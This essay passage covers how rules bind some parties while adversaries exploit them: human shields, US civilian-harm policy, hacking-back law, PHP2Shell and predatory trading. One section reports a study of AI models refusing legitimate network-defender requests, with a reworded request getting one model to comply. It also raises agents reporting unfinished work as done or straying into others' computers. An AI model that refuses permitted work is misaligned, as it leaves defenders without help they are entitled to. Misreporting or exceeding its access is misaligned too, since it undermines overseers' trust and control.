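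It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate shielding. A tank in a barn is difficult to see from 15,000 feet whether or not a family lives next door, and the soldiers had to enter villages to expel the residents. But the Serbian forces had little to lose by shielding, because they were expelling the Albanians anyway and did not need their goodwill. The Taliban depended on Afghan villagers for food, silence and recruits, so they had more to lose by drawing fire onto them. The cover did not save the Serbian campaign, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed in June to withdraw from Kosovo.

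### Whether forced shields count in full

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids the use of civilians as shields. It also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. People forced to act as shields therefore remain civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count their deaths in full when judging proportionality.

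The Red Cross and many scholars think the usual proportionality test must still apply when civilians are used as shields, because those civilians have done nothing to lose their protection. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, argues for relaxing the test, since otherwise a defender gains by breaking the law. Britain's 2004 military manual lets attackers count the enemy's use of shields in their own favour. The first edition of the US Defense Department's manual, in 2015, went further and did not treat the deaths of shields as a bar to an attack. The department reversed this in 2016, though its commanders may still take the enemy's conduct into account.

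Suppose that in the model w is 10 and the attacker discounts the four extra villagers, counting them as one. It then strikes the village 80 per cent of the time. Moving there saves the defender only 5, so he stays in the open and expected civilian deaths fall from 2.5 to 0.9. However, the discount works only if the defender knows about it, believes it and wants to avoid a strike. If the attacker has misjudged him and he moves into the village anyway, expected civilian deaths rise to 4, though the villagers had no say in either side's decision.

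### What civilian deaths cost ISAF

McChrystal's case depended on the claim that killing civilians created more enemies. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested it in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, a working paper that the US Air Force funded. According to Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* (2010), they had records of 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes over the fifteen months to 1 April 2010. They compared districts where ISAF had killed or wounded civilians with otherwise similar districts where it had not.

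The average incident killed or wounded two people. Over the next six weeks, the districts with an incident had about six more clashes than the others. The 25,000 clashes average about one per week in each of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts, so six more in six weeks would double the average rate. The districts where ISAF hurt civilians were probably already more violent than average, which would make the proportional rise smaller. The researchers thought the casualties drove local people to join the insurgents.

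Matching districts in this way can't rule out every other explanation. If ISAF was about to launch an offensive in a district, the offensive could have caused both the civilian casualties and the later clashes. An April 2010 study by ISAF's own advisory team also found that attacks rose, and that the rise lasted fourteen weeks. But Felter led that team, so the study is not an independent check.

The 2010 paper found no such effect in Iraq, and Shapiro warned against using the Iraqi experience to guide policy in Afghanistan. Later work, which Felter and Shapiro summarise, did find a small effect in Iraq. The median incident caused by coalition forces led to about two extra attacks in the average district over two weeks.

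Civilians in Iraq also gave coalition forces fewer tips after government forces killed civilians, and more after insurgents did, according to declassified records analysed in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016). In 2007 and early 2008, the median incident caused by the coalition reduced tips in that province by about 1.6 over the next week. Even this modest loss can matter, because a single tip can lead soldiers to a buried bomb.

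These results may not hold for every army. Jason Lyall (2009) studied Chechnya, where Russian gunners shelled villages more or less at random. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter compared with similar unshelled villages. Brutality can apparently suppress resistance for a time, at least for a government that does not need the population's consent. ISAF did need it, because it aimed to leave behind an Afghan government that people would support.

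ISAF's troops caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident before the directive and 0.02 afterwards. In the first year, civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. The fall began in late May 2009, before McChrystal issued the directive, so the written order cannot explain all of it. War on the Rocks puts the fall in civilian deaths caused by ISAF at 69 per cent by 2012.

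Total civilian deaths nevertheless rose, because insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to the rise. Insurgents who survived a fight because nobody bombed the house could later plant more bombs. Throughout 2009, insurgents hurt about 0.15 civilians per combat incident. That rate might have risen if the Taliban had responded to the directive by moving into villages on a large scale, but its stability is weak evidence that they didn't, because roadside bombs caused most of the harm.

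### What restraint cost the troops

Many soldiers thought the rules were getting them killed. A British sergeant in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back". Nothing in the released text stopped soldiers from returning rifle fire, so he may have been describing a local addition to the rules. An American officer said in spring 2010 that his side was "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory". Afghan government troops, who relied on American firepower, also objected when ISAF withheld it.

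Kolenda used casualty figures to test whether the restrictions had put troops at greater risk. He argued that, if they had, deaths in ground fighting should have shown a lasting rise, because that was when troops would most often call for air strikes or artillery in self-defence. He compared 2006, the year before ISAF's first directive on civilian casualties, with 2012. Adjusted for the size of the force, the death rate in ground engagements was 7 per cent lower in 2012.

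The rate had risen sharply in between. Kolenda attributes this to the surge, the large reinforcement that began in 2009, as new troops fought their way into Taliban strongholds. That is plausible, but the surge and McChrystal's directive came within months of each other, and we cannot separate their effects using these figures. His better evidence is that the rate fell by 22 per cent from 2010 to 2012, although ISAF still restricted air strikes and the number of civilians it killed fell by 41 per cent. Petraeus had by then removed the added restrictions, so this is stronger evidence about his version of the rules than about McChrystal's.

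A low death rate can also hide a military setback. If a platoon breaks off a fight that it would once have ended with a missile, its soldiers survive and the Taliban keep the compound. The Rangers' forced withdrawal would not appear as a failure in Kolenda's figures.

Felter and Shapiro accept that the soldiers' complaints were reasonable, because a soldier who holds fire takes the risk at once, while the benefit comes later and mostly goes to others. But they argue that winning firefights is pointless if it loses the population's support, and that soldiers who spent longer among Afghans tended to understand this. In their example, from Garmsir district in January 2010, a crowd that believed Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at a Marine battalion, concussing several Marines. The rules of engagement would have justified a stronger response, but the Marines did not escalate.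 In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told it where the bombs were.

One battalion's experience proves little, and good relations may explain both the restraint and the tips. More usefully, Felter and Shapiro limit their own reply. In a conventional war between states, they write, civilian casualties do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground. They cite the philosopher Michael Walzer's example of British soldiers clearing cellars in a French town during the First World War. Shouting a warning before throwing in a grenade could save a French family or give a hidden German time to shoot. The moral case for the warning is strong, but throwing the grenade without one would hardly have changed the outcome of the war.

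They also think restraint achieves little if the government it supports is corrupt or unrepresentative. The Afghan government had that reputation, and the Taliban overthrew it in August 2021. Restraint did not win the war, though American policy on air strikes had changed by then.

### Looser rules for air strikes from 2017

In 2017 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, dropped a requirement that Taliban fighters be close to American or Afghan forces before American aircraft could attack them. Neta Crawford, a co-founder of Brown University's Costs of War project, calculated that the number of civilians killed by American-led air strikes rose by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. The number of bombs and missiles rose even more over the same period, from about 1,300 to about 7,400 a year. The extra deaths therefore came from the increase in bombing, since each weapon killed no more civilians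 on average than before.

In February 2020 the Taliban signed an agreement with the United States that committed the Americans to leave, and eighteen months later the Taliban took the country. Supporters of the air campaign can still argue that it helped bring the Taliban to negotiate. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks and reported civilian casualties also rose sharply in Somalia and Yemen after President Trump relaxed targeting rules in his first term.

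### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which Petraeus and McChrystal supported, found that no person or office in the Defense Department was responsible for assessing civilian casualties as a whole. The department filled that gap in 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that the programme's specialists watched who went in and out of a building to establish whether it was a headquarters or a school, and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Some also argued against proposed strikes.

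Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, wanted to close the programme. He had long held that lawyers and restrictive rules of engagement made it harder to defeat enemies, and some soldiers in Afghanistan had said much the same. He later told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". But the programme mostly supplied information and advice, so closing it would leave commanders knowing less about what they were hitting, as well as giving soldiers more freedom to fire.

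According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Hegseth polled commanders in early 2025 on three options for the civilian-protection programme: cut its staff by 65 per cent, keep a small office in Washington, or close it. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most. The commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets, and wrote that the programme's work was "making us more lethal". The Army's civilian leadership disagreed, calling the programme redundant.

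Hegseth went further than the option most of them had chosen. The programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the programme's research and training centre fell from 40 staff to nine. The centre has since developed an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, though that figure does not measure accuracy. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) adds that the administration let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the range of permitted targets.

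In spring 2025 the United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement for 52 days. The Pentagon acknowledges killing 153 civilians and wounding 243. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, counted reports of at least 224 deaths, about as many as in the previous 23 years of American attacks there. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official total for the year excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept put those deaths at more than 220 by July 2026.

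On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Early reports on the military's inquiry attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, only Minab matched an American strike. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, although Fadel and Bowman report that many of those awaiting review appear to be Israeli strikes.

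These deaths are not evidence that the cuts made American forces either more or less effective. The United States was bombing far more than it had a few years earlier, and against different enemies, so civilian deaths would probably have risen under the old system too. The programme's staff were there to check such things as whether a building was still a barracks or had become a school. A full team might therefore have caught the mistake at Minab, though nobody has shown that it would have. Such a mistake does show that a strike can kill civilians and achieve nothing militarily, and an army would give up very little by preventing it.

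Hegseth's argument depends on looser rules bringing better results, and the Yemen campaign does not show that they do. The campaign ended in May 2025 with a truce covering American ships, and two months later the Houthis sank two merchant vessels. Stricter rules might have produced the same outcome or a worse one. The Afghan studies do not settle the question either, because in Yemen and Iran the United States fought mainly from the air and did not depend on villagers for tips. Both campaigns were therefore closer to the conventional wars where Felter and Shapiro think the military case for restraint is weaker. The commanders' argument about misidentified targets, however, applies to any kind of war.

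Hegseth may yet reverse part of the decision. In April 2026 his policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported this, but Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of an international group on protecting civilians that it had helped to found. By then the Pentagon's inspector general had described the department's civilian protection work as largely inactive, a finding that Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* summarises as a breach of federal law and the department's own policy. The department also stopped work in 2025 on a database of civilian harm, which would have made it easier to compare strikes under the old and new rules.

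## Network defenders bound by law and by their own AI tools

Hackers also hide behind other people's computers and routers. Someone attacking a bank will often work through a hijacked home router or university server, so the bank's security staff see an attack coming from a stranger's machine. The staff may have the skill to break into that machine and stop the attack, but the law generally forbids it.

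Many security staff now also work with AI models, and these refuse some requests about hacking because attackers ask for the same things.

### What the law forbids a victim to do

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage someone else's computer by sending it code or commands. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so deleting your own stolen file from the thief's server counts.

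The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including foreign ones whose use affects American commerce. Intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence if, for example, the losses reach $5,000 within a year. People who suffer damage or loss can also sue.

American law exempts the authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not victims who break into their attackers' computers. Good motives may not help either. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision, which held that the purpose of access was irrelevant to whether it was authorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to do the same. An American company that hacked into a server in Amsterdam could therefore break Dutch law as well.

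Victims have much more freedom on their own networks. Aspen Digital sorts common tactics by their likely legality.

| Tactic | Likely legal for a private company? |
|---|---|
| Record all traffic on its own network | Yes |
| Plant decoy files or machines that raise an alarm | Yes |
| Encrypt data automatically when an intruder takes it | Yes |
| Hide a beacon in a file, to report from the thief's computer | Probably not |
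| Set a trap that wipes the thief's computer | Probably not |
| Flood the attacker's network with traffic | Probably not |
| Lock the attacker's files with malicious software | Probably not |

The law is less clear when a company hides a beacon in a file on its own server. If a thief copies the file, the company could argue that it never accessed his computer, because he moved the beacon there himself.

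Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, describe how far a company can go without leaving its own network. In their example, a fraudster emails a finance chief to request a payment. The company's staff build a fake payment site, invite the fraudster to enter his bank details, and record them and his IP address. This is permissible, but installing software on his device to log his keystrokes could break both the hacking law and the wiretapping laws.

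### The refuge this gives attackers

Raghavan and colleagues also imagine an email company that has found the servers of a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment to release them. The company has also found a flaw in the gang's software. It could use the flaw to send victims the keys to their files, but its employees could go to prison for doing so.

The gang can read the law too, so it can expect law-abiding victims to leave its servers alone, though it still has to protect the servers against governments and rival criminals.

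The main argument for hacking back is deterrence. An attacker who might lose his servers, or steal a file that identifies him to the police, may decide that the attack isn't worth the risk. The threat could work even if victims seldom carried it out.

But striking back deters an attacker only if he has something to lose on the machine the victim hits. If he works through a stranger's router and the victim wipes it, the stranger bears most of the damage and the attacker finds another router. A server holding the data he stole is a better target, though he may be renting space on a machine shared with innocent customers.

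Suppose a company is 80 per cent sure that a server belongs to its attacker. Wiping the server saves the company $100,000 if it is right, but does $1 million of damage to a clinic if it is wrong. The expected saving is $80,000 and the expected damage is $200,000, so the company should leave the server alone. It would have to be about 91 per cent sure before the expected saving exceeded the expected damage. But a company that expected to pay for less than 40 per cent of the damage would gain by wiping the server even if it were only 80 per cent sure.

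A ban removes the need to judge how certain each company is, but it also forbids strikes that would have been justified. Making companies liable for the damage could discourage careless strikes without a ban, but only if the clinic could find out who had wiped its server, and a company that hacks in secret has little reason to admit it.

Attackers may also hit back. Raghavan and colleagues cite the American operation against Flax Typhoon, a hacking group based in China. The hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, a reaction that a private company could not count on.

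Companies can lawfully act against attackers through the courts, though this is slower. In 2013 Microsoft worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt about 1,400 botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Criminals had used the software behind them to steal more than $500 million. In 2020 a court order let Microsoft disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, another large botnet, and in 2025 it seized 338 websites from a service that stole passwords. In 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routed traffic through other people's home connections. Court orders work best when the attacker depends on a hosting company or domain registry that will obey them, so a gang with servers in an uncooperative country is still fairly safe.

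### From a general ban to licensed hacking

People have proposed loosening the ban since at least 2013. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill discussed over several sessions of Congress, would let companies hack back. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private shipowners to attack enemy ships. Security Careers Help's *The Privatization of Cyberwarfare* describes the bill as aimed at foreign scam operations. The law review article *Delegating Hacking Back* proposed a narrower change that would let only contractors with a government security clearance hack back.

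The Trump administration at first seemed reluctant to let companies conduct offensive cyber operations. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector", but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he did not mean companies running offensive campaigns, CyberScoop reported. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the rules on hacking back had not changed.

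Five months later, on 12 August, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or disrupt them. A victim may pass what it knows to one of these companies, which can then propose an operation. Two directors, from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

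A victim acting alone is as restricted as before. The programme treats the companies' work as the government's own, so that the Act's existing exception for law enforcement covers it.

The safeguards address some objections to hacking back better than others. A second opinion from officials with access to intelligence should reduce mistakes about who the attacker is. The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract with the government. A company that followed an approved plan but mistakenly hit a clinic might therefore keep the whole bond.

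If an operation goes beyond what the directors approved, the company must stop and report it. The memorandum's examples all involve American people or computers, although much of the accidental harm would presumably fall on foreigners.

The programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction. However, officials are to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes operations easier to approve, but because some criminal gangs work partly for a state, it also raises the chance of provoking a government by accident.

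Lawyers doubt that the companies are safe from lawsuits. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says it is unclear whether people could still sue a participating company under the Act. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* finds no shield against civil claims for collateral damage. Such a shield would attract more companies, but it would also restore the incentive in the clinic example, where the company gains because someone else bears the loss.

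*US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government was still appointing the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. It is too early to know whether the programme will deter anyone. Every operation needs written approval, which may make the programme too slow to stop an attack in progress and better suited to dismantling a gang's equipment over weeks or months.

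### What the military may do

The American government has long allowed its own forces to do what it forbids companies to do. In 2018 Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, adopted a policy called "defend forward". PolicyRisk explains that the command's forces work in or near an adversary's systems to watch it prepare attacks, disrupt its tools and make attacking harder before it strikes. In "hunt forward" missions, they instead look for intruders on the networks of allied countries.

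The Defense Department treats secret work inside foreign networks as traditional military activity, and Congress has written that view into law. Critics object that some of it amounts to covert action carried out without the required presidential findings.

Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that the command took part in the American operations in Venezuela and Iran. The number is hard to interpret because the director did not explain what counted as a mission. In September 2026 the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Katie Sutton, said that the armed forces were asking for far more cyber operations than the available units could carry out (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). At the time, officials were previewing a new strategy that put more emphasis on offence, AI and closer ties with industry (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon cyber strategy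 expected as soon as next week, sources say*, 2026).

The United States as a whole is therefore much less constrained than an American company. But a military unit occupied with Iran gives little protection to a regional hospital whose files attackers have locked. For most victims, the practical alternative to hacking back is to defend their own systems better. The law allows them to do this freely, though their AI tools may restrict them.

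### AI models that refuse defenders

Companies train AI models to refuse requests that could help someone commit a crime. A model over-refuses when it turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Security work is especially prone to over-refusal because a defender who wants to remove malicious software has to ask how it works.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help network defenders. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so every refusal counted as a mistake. The study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3.

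The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. Refusal rates also varied with the wording and the task.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
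| System hardening (making a computer more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate, but few of the refused requests contained it. Only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have included any of the listed words, because the overall refusal rate is so close to the rate for requests without them. The models refused about 36 of those 120 requests and about 255 of the rest.

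In a further test, Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. These results also suggest that the models reacted to requests whose general meaning was close to an attack, so telling defenders to avoid certain words would not solve the problem.

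### When saying you are authorised makes things worse

The researchers found that requests claiming authorisation were refused more often. To check whether the claims were the cause, they rewrote those requests without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the underlying tasks stayed the same.

The highest rate in the study, 50 per cent, was for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. The published percentages imply only about ten such requests, so that figure is weak evidence.

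There is some reason to distrust a user's claim to be authorised, because an attacker can type it as easily as a defender can. Suppose that 6 in 100 defenders and 20 in 100 attackers make the claim. A request that includes it is then more likely to come from an attacker than a request that doesn't, even if most people who make the claim are honest. Ignoring the claim would be safer for defenders than counting it against them, but neither response lets honest defenders prove that they are authorised.

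In one example from the study, Llama refused to write a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, but helped after the researchers reworded the request. Defenders use such programs to find weak logins before an intruder does, and an intruder would use one to get in. The refusal was a mistake in this case, but the text of the request didn't show that.

### How much the refusals cost

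The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more or less often, so its figures are poor evidence about the tools that defenders use at the end of 2026.

The researchers also detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, some of which can appear in a helpful answer. One was "could be used for", so the search would have counted a model's good advice to close a connection because it could be used for an attack as a refusal. Another was "potentially malicious", which is hard to avoid when discussing malware. These phrases may have inflated the refusal rates for system hardening and malware analysis in particular. Hardening's place at the top of the table is surprising because it is almost purely protective.

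Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50 per cent. They concluded that their published rates are upper bounds, but that may not be true of the overall rate. The search flagged only 12 per cent of the full set, so the sample must have contained far more flagged answers than a random draw would. Based on the agreement figures, about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals, as were about 5 of the 100 others. If those proportions hold in the full set, the false alarms and missed refusals roughly cancel out, and the true rate is still about 12 per cent. The published rates for particular tasks could be well above or below the true ones.

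Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, but they report no result, so there is no evidence that refusals lowered any team's score. A student who gets a refusal can reword the request, try another model or do the job by hand, so a 12 per cent refusal rate should reduce performance by less than 12 per cent. These workarounds take time, which matters more during an attack. The researchers also worry that an unsupervised AI agent might fail to secure a machine and still report that it had finished. This is plausible, but they did not test any agents.

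They also did not measure attackers. They argue that refusals burden only defenders, because attackers can obtain models that do not refuse. Such models are available, but they may be less capable than the best ones, in which case refusals still slow attackers down.

If a defender needs 10 hours to fix a flaw and an attacker needs 12 hours to exploit it, the defender has a 2-hour lead. If refusals delay the defender by an hour but force the attacker to use a much weaker model that delays him by 6 hours, the lead grows to 7 hours. If the attacker instead has a model almost as good and loses only half an hour, the lead shrinks to an hour and a half. This study measured only how often models refuse defenders, so it cannot show whether refusals lengthen or shorten the defender's lead.

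### Access that depends on who is asking

AI companies can reduce the burden on defenders by checking who they are. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users who verify their identity fuller help with security work. In April, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited a preview of Claude Mythos to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software. The model can find and fix software flaws on its own. Early access lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have an equally strong model.

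The limit then applies only to people whom the company has not approved. This deals with empty claims, because an attacker can't pass an identity check just by typing that he is on the blue team. In the race example, a verified defender gains an hour because she loses no time to refusals, and her lead becomes 8 hours or 2.5, depending on the attacker's alternative. The American hacking programme changes the law in much the same way, by letting approved companies do what remains a crime for others.

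The checks are likely to favour large organisations with a security department and a legal team. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may not qualify, or may not want to hand over identity documents. The same goes for a hospital with one technician, a researcher in a country the AI company doesn't serve, and perhaps the students in the competition. Some of them could end up worse off if attackers give up on well-protected companies and turn to easier targets.

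Those without access also benefit. When an approved company fixes a flaw in widely used software, the fix protects anyone who installs it. The checks also give criminals a reason to steal a verified account or recruit someone who has one, so the AI company still has to watch what approved users do.

Fuller access to a model does not change the hacking law. Raghavan and colleagues note that a company could use Mythos to find a flaw in ransomware and clean its own machines, but would still break the law if it used the model against the gang's servers. An AI agent could also break the law by accident. If an intruder has taken over a device on the company's network, an agent sent to deal with him might follow the connection into someone else's computer. The company would be liable even though no employee had chosen to do this.

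### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders using AI found a serious problem before attackers did. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) notes that security researchers discovered two critical flaws in it with the help of AI. Together the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

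The researchers had planned a coordinated disclosure, in which the people who know of a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. This is another limit that attackers do not share, and it works only while the secret holds. Details leaked before the planned date. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts in that period.

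Much wider attack activity began shortly after the patches came out on 21 October. Published patches tend to have this effect because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. AI probably made that quicker. The security company Wiz said that the leading models had made it substantially easier to turn the flaw, which was about ten years old, into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

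After PHP was repaired, the owner of every affected server still had to install the new version. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and updating WordPress, the popular website software built on PHP, did not fix the flaws in PHP itself. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the repairs. Rather than wait, the Dutch national cyber security centre took its own website offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

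It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. WatchTowr, a security company, reported attempts to exploit both flaws on the day the patches came out, but Alspach says it did not establish how many organisations the attackers had broken into. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) covers attacks on security equipment whose owners had left its control pages open to the internet.

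The defenders therefore found the flaws before the attackers did, but failed to repair them before the first attacks. They failed because of a leak, which had little to do with the hacking law or a model's refusals. Permission to hack back would hardly have helped the owner of an unrepaired server, who mainly needed the new version of PHP.

The case is weaker evidence about verified access, because the reports do not establish whether the researchers had special access to the models they used, or which models the attackers used. By December people were asking whether the alarm had been justified, a question Irei takes up. Even a small number of break-ins would not settle it, because the flaws could have been harder to exploit than they looked, or the emergency repairs and website closures could have worked.

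## Traders whose limits others can predict

Published patches helped attackers find the PHP flaws. In financial markets, rivals can similarly use a trader's own rules to predict what the trader will soon have to buy or sell.

A bank may order its traders to sell once their losses reach a set amount. A lender can demand more cash or collateral, known as a margin call, and sell the borrower's holdings if the borrower doesn't provide it. Some investment funds have charters or legal obligations that require them to sell the bonds of a company that restructures its debts. An index fund promises to hold the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, so it has to trade when the list changes.

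A legal ban also makes traders predictable. Honest traders place orders they are willing to carry out, so other people read those orders as a sign of real demand. A cheat can exploit that trust by placing fake orders.

### A sale that rivals expect

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) models a market where a few large traders, such as hedge funds, know that one of them must sell. Everyone else is a long-term investor, who will hold more of the asset only at a lower price. Each large trader can hold only a limited amount, so together they cannot buy enough to lift the price to the asset's long-run value.

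In their numerical example there are 40 shares with an expected final value of 140, and the price moves by 1 for each share that the large traders buy or sell:

price = 140 - (40 - shares held by the large traders)

Two large traders hold 8 shares each, so the price is 116. One of them gets into difficulty and must sell everything. The other can hold up to 10 shares and wants to reach that limit, because the shares are cheap at any price below 140.

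Suppose the second trader waits. The forced sale lowers the price from 116 to 108, and the seller gets 112 a share on average, or 896 in all. The second trader then buys 2 more shares and the price settles at 110.

A trader who predicts the forced sale does better by selling his own 8 shares at the same time. The price then drops to 100, and both sellers get only 108 on average. Once the forced sale is over, he buys 10 shares while the price climbs back to 110. He pays 105 on average, which is less than the 108 the price would have fallen to from the forced sale alone. He gains even more if he can sell before the forced seller starts.

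| What the second trader does | Forced seller receives | Second trader's net cost of ending with 10 shares | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the sale is over | 896 | 218 | 108 |
| Sells at the same time | 864 | 186 | 100 |
| Sells first | 832 | 154 | 100 |

In each case, the second trader gains what the forced seller loses. The long-term investors break even because they sell back the extra shares at the prices they paid.

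The second trader keeps selling below 110, although he knows the price will return to that level. He sells his last share for about 101 and buys it back for about 100.50. This works only because the other trader has to keep selling. If the other trader were free to stop, nobody could count on the price falling further.

### Pushing a trader over its limit

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also considered traders who must sell when their wealth falls to a certain level. Rivals can trigger these forced sales, just as the opponent in the coin game can ring the bell.

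Suppose the first trader in the example has borrowed 850 against its 8 shares, and the lender will force a sale if the trader's own stake falls below 20. At a price of 116, the shares are worth 928, leaving a stake of 78. If the rival sells his 8 shares, the price falls to 108, the stake shrinks to 14, and the lender forces a sale that brings in 832, less than the loan. Without the lender's rule, the rival would have had to buy back his shares at the prices he sold them for, and would have gained nothing.

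One trader's failure can cause others. A second forced sale lowers the price further, so the remaining traders need more wealth to survive. In one of the paper's examples, a loss at a single fund can cause three others to fail that would otherwise have been safe.

The stock market crash of October 1987 had some of these features. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares automatically as prices fall. According to the official Brady Report, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, aggressive traders sold ahead of those automatic sales, and this triggered more of them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise large investors to keep their risk rules flexible and confidential.

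However, a fund that borrows cannot easily keep its positions confidential, because lenders want to see them. Lenders also offer good terms partly because they can force a sale before the fund's money runs out. A fund that refused all these conditions would be safer from rivals but might not be able to borrow, so the limit can be worth accepting even though rivals exploit it.

### Long-Term Capital Management

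Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. When Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, frightened investors moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, and many of those prices moved apart. The losses nearly forced the fund to sell.

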